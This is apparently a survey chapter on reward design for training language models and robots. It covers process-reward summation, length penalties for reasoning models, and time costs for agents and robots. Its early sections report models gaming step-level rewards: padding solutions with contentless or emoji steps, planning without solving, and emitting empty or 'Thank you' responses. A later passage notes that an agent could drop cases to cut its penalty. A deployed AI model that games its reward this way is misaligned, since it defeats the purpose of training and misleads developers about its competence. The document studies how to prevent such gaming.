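Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the sum of its step scores plus 5 for a correct answer. Its responses became longer and contained more steps. In one response, the first steps were phrases such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 without containing any mathematics. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word. These scored 0.12 to 0.20, but every score was positive, and the response received a total reward of 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the response must have had well over a hundred steps.

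Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, Clip, replaces a step's score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A good step earns nothing and a poor one costs something, so padding can never increase the total. Such a reward could encourage a model to write too few steps, for the same reason that negative constants make agents end an episode early.

The second correction, Delta, gives each step a reward equal to its score minus the next step's score. The last step gets only the reward for the answer, and the step before it keeps its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the step rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The step rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, whereas under plain summation every early step also gets credit for the padding that follows it. The intermediate scores cancel as in potential-based shaping, but Delta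 uses the opposite sign and leaves the first step's score in the total. It therefore limits what the agent can gain from step scores but does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

| Reward added to that for correct answers | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Sum of step scores | 11.16% |
| Clip | 30.30% |
| Delta | 30.68% |
| Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The model's accuracy before training was 24.90%, so training with the raw step scores made it much worse. The table gives their result after only one pass through the data because accuracy fell further after that. The corrections prevented this drop, but it is harder to tell from this table whether they also made the step scores useful. The best result exceeds that of the plain reward by less than one percentage point, which is about one standard error on a test of 5,000 problems. However, across six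 models of up to 7 billion parameters, adding the corrected scores improved all but one of the results.

Gao and colleagues also tested older remedies on artificial solutions they had padded with repetitions. Subtracting a constant for each step and dividing the reward by length both still left some padded solutions with a higher reward than the original. A deduction stops padding only if it exceeds the score of the added step.

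### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Stop Summation* to replace the sum of step scores with the lowest score. One false step makes a proof invalid, however many true steps it has, and adding good steps cannot raise the lowest score. Their method, PURE, approximates the minimum by giving low scores nearly all the weight. The lowest score counts against the step that received it and every step before it, but barely against the steps after it.

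In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training on the sum of a reward model's scores collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The reward model gave positive scores to the planning at the start of a solution and negative scores to mistakes in the working, so the mathematics model learned to plan without solving anything, rather than to pad its solutions.

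Training on the weakest step stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached 49.3%, about the same as rewarding correct answers alone (48.3%). On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of the answer-only reward in about 30% as many training steps. This is the clearest evidence here that step rewards can speed up learning, but the gain did not last. At training step 270, the step-based reward was still rising while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though nothing followed.

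This failure makes sense because removing a step can never lower the minimum and may raise it, so a model that struggles to write flawless steps gains by writing fewer. Another version failed because it subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts at every step. This amounted to a constant deduction per step, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one enormous step.

Supplying the true answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that increase comes from a test of 40 competition problems, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without that test, the three methods' averages are within one percentage point of each other. On two other starting models, however, the combination leads by about 2.5 points or more even when that test is excluded.

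Checking responses against true answers did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step rewards, some responses reached the right answer but repeated themselves at length. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates after they first appeared. Treating repetitive responses as wrong helped little, because the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed.

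Later work has not produced a general remedy. *ViStep-RL* succeeded with subgoals that a program can verify, but only some tasks have such subgoals. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward on linear algebra and logic problems, with scores from a language model, from rules that checked intermediate values and from the model's own uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal at any of three model sizes. The paper gives no figures for these attempts. It attributes the failure partly to each kind of problem needing its own scoring rule.

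### When step rewards follow quality

Step rewards can still carry information about the finished work. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as agents on ten tasks that required building a predictive model from a table of data. The agents planned, inspected the data, fitted models and submitted one. The reward weighted predictive performance at 0.55, checks on the code and working process at 0.30 and the plan at 0.15, then subtracted penalties. A serious fault, such as training on data reserved for testing, cut the reward for that step to zero. After submission, the evaluators measured quality once on hidden test data.

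In nine of the ten tasks, runs with a higher final reward tended to have higher quality. The average rank correlation within tasks was 0.30, with a confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.43. When Tsymbalov and colleagues pooled the runs from all tasks, the correlation was slightly negative.

Reward can rise with quality within each task but fall with quality across tasks, because tasks differ in how easily they yield each. In an invented example, three runs on one task have rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and qualities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Three runs on another have rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and qualities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Within each task, runs with more reward have higher quality. Across all six runs the correlation is −0.66, because the second task gives more reward and is harder to do well. Reward levels can easily differ between tasks in *GRACE-DS*, where the list of checks depends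 on the defects in each dataset.

Which correlation matters for training depends on which runs are compared. Group-normalised training compares only attempts at the same prompt, so it relies on the correlation within tasks. A developer who collects runs from many tasks and keeps the highest-reward ones for further training relies on the pooled correlation, and would mostly be selecting runs from tasks that give high rewards.

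Part of the positive correlation is built in because the final reward includes performance on the hidden test. Leaving out the final submission and the hidden test reduces the average correlation to 0.18. That figure still reflects scores on validation data, so it does not isolate the value of checking the process.

The agents in *GRACE-DS* were also not trained on the reward, and even prompting them to pursue it weakened its link with quality. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the reward, it rose by at most 0.014, while quality fell by 0.039 in one version and 0.050 in another. Training pushes a model towards the reward far more strongly than a prompt does. Cheng and colleagues' process reward model was good at choosing among finished answers. Picking the best of 1,024 by its scores gave 62.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But a model trained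 on the same kind of score was eventually rewarded for saying "Thank you." Unlike choosing among finished answers, training keeps changing the answers and can produce kinds of answer that the reward model never learned to judge.

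## Penalising length in reasoning models

A reasoning model makes another pass through its network for every token it writes, so response length is a rough measure of response time. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) timed a 7-billion-parameter model deciding whether short stories contained plot holes. It wrote about 400 tokens per story in 3.10 seconds before training and about 115 in 0.97 seconds afterwards, a similar speed of 118 to 129 tokens a second. When the researchers ran the whole test set in parallel, the time per story fell from 0.13 to 0.06 seconds, a proportionally smaller drop than in the number of tokens. Token counts therefore predict one user's wait better than they predict the cost of running a busy server.

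Developers began to include length in the reward in early 2025. Kimi k1.5 favoured responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt. L1 used LCPO, described in the first section, to train a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. Most later methods use one of the forms below, where L is the number of tokens, c is the penalty per token, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

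| Form | Reward |
|---|---|
| Price on every answer | correct − cL |
| Price on correct answers only | correct × (1 − cL) |
| Free budget of B tokens | correct − c·max(0, L − B) |
| Price scaled by difficulty | correct × (1 − csL), where s is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Strength λ adjusted during training | correct − λ·max(0, L/B − 1) |

### Charging every answer or only correct ones

Suppose the chance of a correct answer after L thousand tokens is p(1 − exp(−L)), where p is the chance with unlimited time, and the price is 0.1 per thousand tokens. If every answer pays, the expected reward is

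p(1 − exp(−L)) − 0.1L,

and the best length is ln(10p) thousand tokens. An easy problem with p = 1 gets 2,303 tokens. A hard one with p = 0.2 gets only 693, which leaves a 10% chance of solving it. If p is 0.1 or less, the best policy answers without any reasoning.

If only correct answers pay, the expected reward is

p(1 − exp(−L))(1 − 0.1L).

Here p multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect the best length, which is about 2,180 tokens for every problem. The chance of solving the hard problem rises to 18%. Applying the length penalty only to right answers is called gating. It preserves the model's effort on hard problems, whereas a penalty on every answer would remove that effort.

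Group-normalised training widens the gap between penalising all answers for length and penalising only correct ones. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers of 1,000, 1,000, 3,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. If the penalty applies to wrong answers, the rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model then learns to give shorter wrong answers to problems it cannot yet solve. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all four rewards are zero and the group provides no training signal.

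The gate gives the model no direct incentive to shorten its wrong answers, which also contain a lot of unnecessary reasoning. *APR* measured how much of a model's reasoning comes after it first reaches its final answer. The share was 39.8% in correct responses and 42.5% in wrong ones.

A length penalty that applies only to correct answers also needs a floor on the reward. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer longer than 10,000 tokens has a negative reward and ranks below a wrong one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Its responses averaged 12,158 tokens on AIME25, the 2025 edition of a hard American school maths competition. A correct response of that length would earn −0.22.

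### How normalisation cancels the price

As explained in the first section, even a tiny length penalty acts at full strength when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose the four answers of 1,000, 1,000, 3,000 and 3,000 tokens are all correct. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right and two wrong answers would get the same advantages without a penalty. Training therefore pushes the model away from a correct 3,000-token answer as strongly as it would from a wrong one.

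The size of the penalty per token does matter when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If only two of the four are correct, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 3,000, the gated rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.23, 0.74, −0.98 and −0.98. The gap between the short and the long correct answer is 0.49, compared with 2 when all four were correct. A fixed penalty per token therefore favours short answers about four times as strongly on the problem that the model always solves.

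Peng and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They trained two models on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on AIME25 and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. DeepScaleR is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning. "Linear price" is group-normalised training with a gated length penalty, and DDCA is the remedy the next subsection describes.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
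|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, untrained | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| No length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Linear price | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR, untrained | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| No length penalty | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| Linear price | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| DDCA | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

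Compared with training without a penalty, the linear length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points on the easy word problems in GSM8K and by 2 to 3 points on the competition problems. Responses on GSM8K were a sixth or a quarter as long as those from models trained without a penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the runs without a penalty used a slightly different algorithm and none of the models were trained on GSM8K.

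The simplest correction is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The advantages are then ±0.1 in the group of four correct answers and ±0.5 in a group with two right and two wrong answers, so the length penalty keeps the weight the developer gave it relative to correctness. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also omits this division, so that groups with small differences in reward produce small updates.

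Another approach is to normalise each component of the reward before adding them up. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) explains that GDPO, a method from early 2026, does this to stop strong signals from drowning out weak ones. Suppose a developer normalises correctness and brevity separately and weights them at 1 and 0.1. In the group of four correct answers, correctness does not vary, so it contributes nothing, while brevity contributes ±0.1. The weight has its intended effect as long as the developer does not normalise the total again. However, separate normalisation still hides how much the answers differ in length, so answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens would get the same ±0.1 as answers of 1,000 and 3,000.

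Li and colleagues argue that fixed weights are still a problem because a response with the right format and a short, wrong answer can get the same total reward as one with the right format and a long, correct answer. Training then favours neither. Their method, GRAB, chooses new weights for each group. It standardises the rewards and finds the weights, adding up to 1, that minimise the variance of the weighted sum. Rewards that carry the same information therefore share their influence. For example, if two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, the first two get weights of 0.26 each and the third gets 0.47.

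This flexibility disappears when only two rewards vary, because equal weights then always give the smallest variance, whatever the correlation, unless the two rewards agree perfectly. GRAB also normalises the final total, so in a group where only length varies, length again has its full effect. On video questions, Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model wrote 13% to 39% fewer tokens and stayed close in accuracy to versions with hand-tuned weights. The main practical benefit is that developers do not have to search for those weights.

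### Comparing correct answers with one another

Peng and colleagues attribute the failure of the linear price to two faults. They call the first dilution of the length baseline. If a share s of the attempts is correct and the correct ones average M tokens, subtracting the group mean gives a correct answer of L tokens an advantage of

(1 − s) − c(L − sM).

The formula compares an attempt's length, L, with sM, where s is the fraction of attempts that are correct and M is the mean length of the correct ones. The natural comparison is with M. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with lengths of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their mean length is 3,000 tokens, but the formula compares them with a quarter of that, 750 tokens, so it penalises both. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, their advantages are 0.625 and 0.425. Comparing them with M would give 0.85 and 0.65.

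Dilution therefore lowers the advantage of every correct answer by the same amount, here 0.225. This weakens the push towards correct answers, but the gap in advantage between the short and long correct answers stays at 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation would rescale all these numbers without changing their order.

The second fault is that a fixed penalty on length ignores difficulty. Peng and colleagues argue that it is too harsh on hard problems, which need long solutions, and too lenient on easy ones. They are right about hard problems, but their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and that division makes the penalty act most strongly where every answer is right. In their own table, the linear penalty did the most damage on the easiest problems.

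The proposed remedy, DDCA, calculates the advantage for correctness as usual and handles length separately. For each correct answer, it measures how many standard deviations the length is above or below the average for correct answers. A sigmoid function converts that number to a score between 0 and 1, and DDCA subtracts the average score of the other correct answers. It then multiplies the result by the share of attempts that succeeded, so the pressure to be brief grows as the problem gets easier. In a group of eight with two correct answers, of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the length terms are −0.12 and +0.12 before the overall penalty weight is applied. If all eight are correct and four have each length, the terms are −0.26 and +0.26.

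DDCA restored the accuracy that the linear length penalty had lost on GSM8K. Across four benchmarks, R1-Distill-1.5B trained with DDCA averaged 68.5% accuracy with 4,908 tokens, compared with 68.1% and 6,061 tokens when trained without a length penalty. DeepScaleR averaged 72.2% with 3,095 tokens under DDCA, compared with 72.5% and 4,182 tokens without a length penalty.

Peng and colleagues also removed each half of the method in turn. Without the scaling for difficulty, accuracy on AIME25 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the untrained model's score, while accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) hardly changed. When they included wrong answers in the length comparison, responses on MATH-500 lengthened from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less. Diluting the comparison therefore weakened the shortening in this test, although the derivation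 had predicted an excessive penalty. Peng and colleagues describe the fault both as dilution and as an excessive penalty.

Small differences on AIME25 deserve little weight. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and in a separate test of three penalty strengths, the best setting reached 24.9%, below the 26.5% in the main comparison.

### How much a long correct answer should earn

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the length penalty with a smaller reward for long correct answers. For each training problem, it records the shortest correct answer the model has produced. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record and 0.5 if it is longer, and a wrong answer earns 0. The record gets shorter as the model improves but never gets longer, so a lucky guess can set a length that the model cannot match reliably.

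The reward for a long correct answer determines how much accuracy the model should give up for brevity. Suppose a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns r, and a wrong answer earns 0. A short attempt then has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success exceeds r times that of a long attempt. If long attempts succeed 80% of the time and short ones 45%, then at r = 0.5 a long attempt earns 0.40 on average and a short one 0.45, so the best policy gives up 35 percentage points of accuracy. At r = 0.7, a long attempt earns 0.56 and is the better choice. At r = 0, a short attempt with any chance of success is better than a long one.

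Bian and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with four values of r.

| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.92% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |

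The harshest setting scored long correct answers like wrong ones and destroyed most of the model's ability. This reward is gated, so gating alone does not protect accuracy. The mildest setting cut length by almost half on MATH-500 and by 37% on AIME24, while accuracy rose on both.

Bian and colleagues prefer r = 0.5, partly because they judge models by accuracy per thousand tokens. That ratio can be very misleading. The harshest setting scored 61.4, compared with 23.3 for r = 0.5, but got most problems wrong on all five benchmarks.

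With r = 0.5, responses on the five benchmarks became 65.5% shorter and average accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.8%. For Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, responses became 77.2% shorter and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.1%. Shorter answers also allow more attempts within a fixed token budget. When Bian and colleagues selected the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME24 problems by vote, with 200,000 tokens per problem, the version with shorter answers beat the original by 12.2 percentage points.

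The method also divides advantages by the number of correct answers in the group instead of the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation made responses 1.3 to 1.8 times as long, with higher accuracy on AIME24 (35.4%) but lower accuracy on MATH-500 (77.4%). The earlier arithmetic would suggest shorter responses, because dividing by the standard deviation penalises length most strongly when every answer is correct. The effect within a single group evidently does not determine how long a model's answers become over a whole training run.

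### Free budgets

Some length penalties apply only to tokens beyond a set budget, so reasoning of ordinary length is not penalised. Zhuang and colleagues used such a penalty to train models that choose among listed options and report a probability for each. The reward is the improvement in those probabilities after reasoning, minus 0.0001 for each token beyond the budget. The penalty applies whether or not the answer is right.

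The tests covered several budgets on a model with 4 billion parameters. The held-out questions resemble the training data. DecisionPivot is a set of decisions that require computation, such as applying a list of conflicting rules to a case. The decisions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and a model must get both right. Every test capped generation at 4,096 tokens.

| Budget | Tokens, held-out | Accuracy, held-out | Pairs correct, DecisionPivot |
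|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,140 | 74.35% | 60.4% |
| 512 | 511 | 74.58% | 52.9% |
| 2,048 | 677 | 74.28% | 59.2% |
| 3,072 | 722 | 74.82% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.48% | 61.7% |

The tightest budget halves the length on the held-out questions without reducing accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on DecisionPivot by 7.5 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the held-out questions would choose this budget.

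Zhuang and colleagues then grouped the DecisionPivot questions by how long the model had reasoned about them before this training. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. With a budget of 3,072 tokens, accuracy in the second group fell by 4.2 points. The penalty therefore lowered accuracy on questions that needed long reasoning, even though it did not apply to tokens within the budget.

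Before this training, a 9-billion-parameter model ran into the 4,096-token limit on 54% of DecisionPivot questions. Learning to stop raised its accuracy on those questions by 7.3 points, and the share of correct pairs rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. A 27-billion-parameter model already averaged only 313 tokens of reasoning, and the same training changed little.

### Aiming at a target length

Choosing a price by hand is awkward because a model's habits change during training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, ask the developer for a target length instead. They treat the task as maximising correctness subject to average length staying at or below the target B. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as the price of breaking the limit. The pure form of the method maximises

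expected correctness − λ·(average L/B − 1).

Training alternates between improving the model with λ fixed and changing λ by a small multiple of (average L/B − 1). With a step size of 0.005, λ rises by 0.005 when responses average twice the target length. λ falls when the average is below the target.

The pure form of the penalty would reward very short answers, so Li and colleagues penalise only tokens beyond the target. They subtract this penalty from a score of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, then clip the result to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already has the minimum reward, so its length cannot lower it further. Clipping therefore makes the penalty gated, so that it affects only correct answers, an effect that Li and colleagues do not discuss.

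With R1-Distill-1.5B and a target of 4,000 tokens, the penalty strength λ peaked at around training step 150 and was close to zero by step 450. Responses to the training problems shrank from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target, because nothing in the reward encourages longer responses. On four competition benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9% while length fell by 62.7%, to 5,873 tokens. A constant λ of 0.1 gave 31.5% accuracy and 6,635 tokens, so adjusting λ during training produced more accurate and shorter responses.

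Adjusting λ could not make up for a target that was too tight. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger model that scored 75.5% with nearly 20,000 tokens per response. A target of 12,000 tokens cut length by 26.2% and accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A target of 8,000 cut length by 38.4% and accuracy by 5.5 points, and a constant λ did almost as badly.

### Points that no price can reach

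A fixed price has another limit, which no choice of weights can remove. Suppose a model can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 60% |
| Medium | 3,000 | 70% |
| Long | 5,000 | 90% |

All three policies are on the frontier between quality and speed, because none of them is both shorter and more accurate than another. If the reward subtracts c for every token, the medium policy beats the short one only if c is below 0.00005 and beats the long one only if c is above 0.0001, so no value of c makes it the best of the three. On a graph of accuracy against length, the medium policy lies below the straight line between the other two, and maximising a weighted sum of accuracy and length never selects such a point. A gated penalty also fails to select it in this example.

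Frontiers can have dents of this kind when the first part of the work achieves little, as with the proof in an earlier section. Whether the dent matters depends on the developer's aim. If only the average length counts, the developer can use the short policy on half the problems and the long one on the rest. This takes 3,000 tokens on average and gets 75% right, which is better than the medium policy. If every answer has to fit within 3,000 tokens, the mixture is useless because half its answers are over the limit.

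Exempting some tokens from the penalty solves this. If the first 3,000 tokens are exempt and each further token has a penalty of 0.0002, the short, medium and long policies receive rewards of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50, so the medium policy is best. The pure Lagrangian method does not solve the problem, because at any moment it still maximises a weighted sum. The short and long policies tie at a penalty of 0.000075 per token, so an adjustable penalty would make the model switch between those two. Li and colleagues penalise only tokens beyond the target, which removes both this problem and the bonus for very short answers.

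### Choosing which tokens to charge for

The methods described so far penalise every excess token equally, although some tokens contribute far more to the answer than others. *APR* found that nearly 45% of a typical reasoning trace comes after the model first states its final answer. In R1-Distill-1.5B's responses to MATH-500, that early answer matched the one the model ended with 95.8% of the time, so the checking in between rarely changed the answer. *APR* proposes penalising only the tokens after the answer has settled.

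Removing the repeated checks can raise accuracy when length is limited. Among responses that ran past 8,192 tokens without finishing, about 23% on average across four benchmarks already contained the right answer, but the model got no credit because it kept checking. Bian and colleagues cut 62% to 77% of the tokens, which is more than the checks after the answer usually take up, so their models probably also dropped some of the work that leads up to the answer.

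In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce SWAP, a method that directly estimates the value of each part of a response. It cuts the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens and measures how much each chunk raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Only 4% of chunks raised it by more than 0.5. SWAP penalises correct responses that are longer than the median correct response in their group, and puts most of the penalty on the chunks that contributed least. If the median is 2,000 tokens, a correct response of 3,000 tokens receives a total penalty of 0.5.

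The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for R1-Distill-1.5B. All the trained versions also earned a reward for chunks that made the correct answer more likely.

| Length penalty | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| None | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed amount per chunk | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Total spread evenly over chunks | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

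SWAP, which puts the length penalty on the least useful chunks of a response, used a quarter fewer tokens than spreading the same total penalty evenly, with equal average accuracy. On AIME25, however, its accuracy was lower, at 23.3% compared with 25.4%. Deducting a fixed amount per chunk, regardless of how much work a problem needs, produced the shortest responses, but accuracy on both years' AIME problems fell below the untrained model's.

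SWAP requires the correct answer to every training problem, and its results depend on the weight given to the chunk rewards. As Li and colleagues increased this weight, accuracy on MATH-500 held up while length fell from 3,374 to 1,868 tokens. On AIME problems, accuracy dropped sharply once the weight passed about 0.4.

### When brevity is free

Many reports compare a model trained with a length penalty to the same model before training, which credits the penalty with gains that other parts of the reward produced. Without a length penalty, the SWAP version of R1-Distill-1.5B gained 4.8 percentage points in accuracy and its outputs became 41% shorter. Adding the penalty brought another 0.9 points and removed 39% of the remaining tokens. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, training without a penalty accounted for 3.1 of the 3.5 points that DDCA gained. Bian and colleagues left the equivalent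 comparison for future work, so their accuracy gains are weak evidence of the penalty's own effect.

Responses can become shorter even when training doesn't reward brevity. Gurung and colleagues rewarded their model only for a correct verdict on the plot hole. Its accuracy rose from 57% to 89%, and its responses shrank from 400 tokens to 115. On a second task, planning the next chapter of a novel, training on plan quality shortened responses less, from 832 tokens to 721. A model that has learned a better way to solve a task may need fewer words, and the reduction depends on the task.

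Some gains on subjects other than mathematics are weaker than they look. On a subset of GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, R1-Distill-1.5B improved from 17.2% to 22.7% under Leash and from 16.0% to 25.4% under ExpThink. Guessing would score about 25%. The model scored below that before this training, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer, so shorter reasoning may have helped it finish without improving its knowledge of science or its reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 35.2% to 47.2% under ExpThink is better evidence that the benefit can extend beyond mathematics.

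Accuracy falls most clearly when a model must fit hard problems into a length chosen in advance. In Li and colleagues' comparison for SWAP, the 7-billion-parameter versions of L1 used about 60% fewer tokens than the original model. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on MATH-500 but by 8 to 9 points on AIME24. Together with the results for StartLux-Decision and for Leash's 8,000-token target, this suggests that shortening responses does not reduce accuracy while training removes repeated checking, runaway responses and detours on problems the model already solves. Accuracy starts to fall once the reward makes the model skip computation that the answer depends on, and testing on easy questions does not show where that point lies.

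The size of these effects is hard to compare across papers. For the same untrained R1-Distill-1.5B, reported accuracy ranges from 26.7% to 31.4% on AIME24 and from 62.0% to 71.8% on AMC23, an easier competition. Most accuracy gains and losses from length penalties are smaller than these differences, so only comparisons within one paper are informative. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with one checkable answer. Larger models may produce less unnecessary text to begin with, as the 27-billion-parameter decision model did. However, the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 shortened proportionally more than those of the smaller models, and its accuracy still improved.

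## Rewarding speed in robots and tool-using agents

For a reasoning model working without tools, the number of tokens is a fair measure of time. But a robot spends most of its time moving, and an agent that uses tools spends much of its time waiting for a search engine or other tool to respond. A developer who wants either to work faster has to decide whether to count seconds, actions, tool calls or tokens.

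Suppose an agent needs facts from the web. Each search takes 10 seconds and uses 100 tokens, and the model reasons at 100 tokens a second. The table ignores the time it takes to write a search request.

| Way of working | Seconds | Tool calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches, one after another | 30 | 3 | 300 |
| The same three searches at once | 10 | 3 | 300 |
| Ten searches at once, in case some help | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
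| One search, then 1,500 tokens of reasoning | 25 | 1 | 1,600 |

A penalty on tokens or calls is the same for the first two rows, so it gives the agent no reason to run searches in parallel. A penalty on seconds does, but it does not increase with the seven extra searches in the third row. It also adds noise to training, because the same behaviour earns less when a delay outside the agent's control, such as a slow website, adds time.

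### Charging for unfinished work

Some agents have several jobs open at once, such as a queue of insurance claims. The usual aim is to minimise the average time from a claim's arrival to its completion. A developer can build this aim into the reward by deducting, at each decision, the number of open claims multiplied by the time since the previous decision.

Each case adds one unit to this charge for every unit of time it stays open. If case i arrives at time aᵢ and finishes at time fᵢ, and Nⱼ cases are open during interval j of length Δtⱼ, then

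Σⱼ Nⱼ·Δtⱼ = Σᵢ (fᵢ − aᵢ).

The left side is the total charge, and the right side is the total completion time. So if the number of cases is fixed, there is no discounting and every case is finished, the policy with the highest return has the lowest average completion time.

Suppose two claims arrive together, one needing an hour of work and the other five. If the agent does the short one first, the claims finish after 1 and 6 hours, an average of 3.5, and the charge is 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7. If it does the long one first, they finish after 5 and 6 hours, an average of 5.5, and the charge is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11.

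A reward of 1 for each completed claim gives a total of 2 in either order, so without discounting the agent has no incentive to work faster. Making the reward larger for quick completions can favor a policy that is slower on average. If the reward for each claim is 1 divided by its completion time in hours, finishing two claims after 1 and 20 hours earns 1.05, while finishing both after 4 hours earns 0.5. The first policy earns about twice as much, even though its average completion time is 10.5 hours instead of 4.

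The penalty for an open case stops when the case closes, so an agent that can drop cases can reduce its penalty by dropping them rather than resolving them.

### What a failure should cost

A robot that does one job at a time always has one case open, so the charge becomes a plain cost per second. If failing ends the attempt and costs nothing more, the best policy may be to fail at once, as with the heavy per-step cost in an earlier section. The usual remedy is an extra penalty C for failure. If an attempt lasts T seconds and succeeds with probability p, the expected return is

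−T − (1 − p)C.

For every success to earn more than every failure, C has to exceed the longest time allowed for an attempt.

If the robot starts each attempt as soon as the last one ends, its throughput is p/T. The policy with the highest throughput also maximises the expected return when C equals that policy's average time per success, T/p. A larger C favours more caution.

If a careful robot succeeds in 95% of its attempts, at 180 seconds each, and a hasty one succeeds in 90%, at 120 seconds each, they complete 19 and 27 jobs an hour respectively. The hasty robot saves 60 seconds per attempt but fails five more times per hundred attempts, so it earns more reward than the careful robot when C is below 1,200 seconds and less when C is above that.

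Throughput can also favour robots that work fast but fail often. A robot that takes 20 seconds per attempt but succeeds only 30% of the time completes 54 jobs an hour, more than either of the others. If the job is to carry cups, it also drops 126 an hour. Throughput reflects the time lost to failures but not the damage they cause, and a large failure penalty corrects for this.

### Laundry, coffee and boxes

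*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used a reward of this form on real robots. The model, also called π∗0.6, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms. The control system sends the arms 50 position commands a second. The reward has three parts.

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step before the last | −1 |
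| Last step of a successful attempt | 0 |
| Last step of a failed attempt | −C |

People decide whether each attempt succeeded. C is a large constant whose value Amin and colleagues do not report. There is no discounting. If a step is one command to the arms, a successful attempt that takes 200 seconds loses about 10,000 points.

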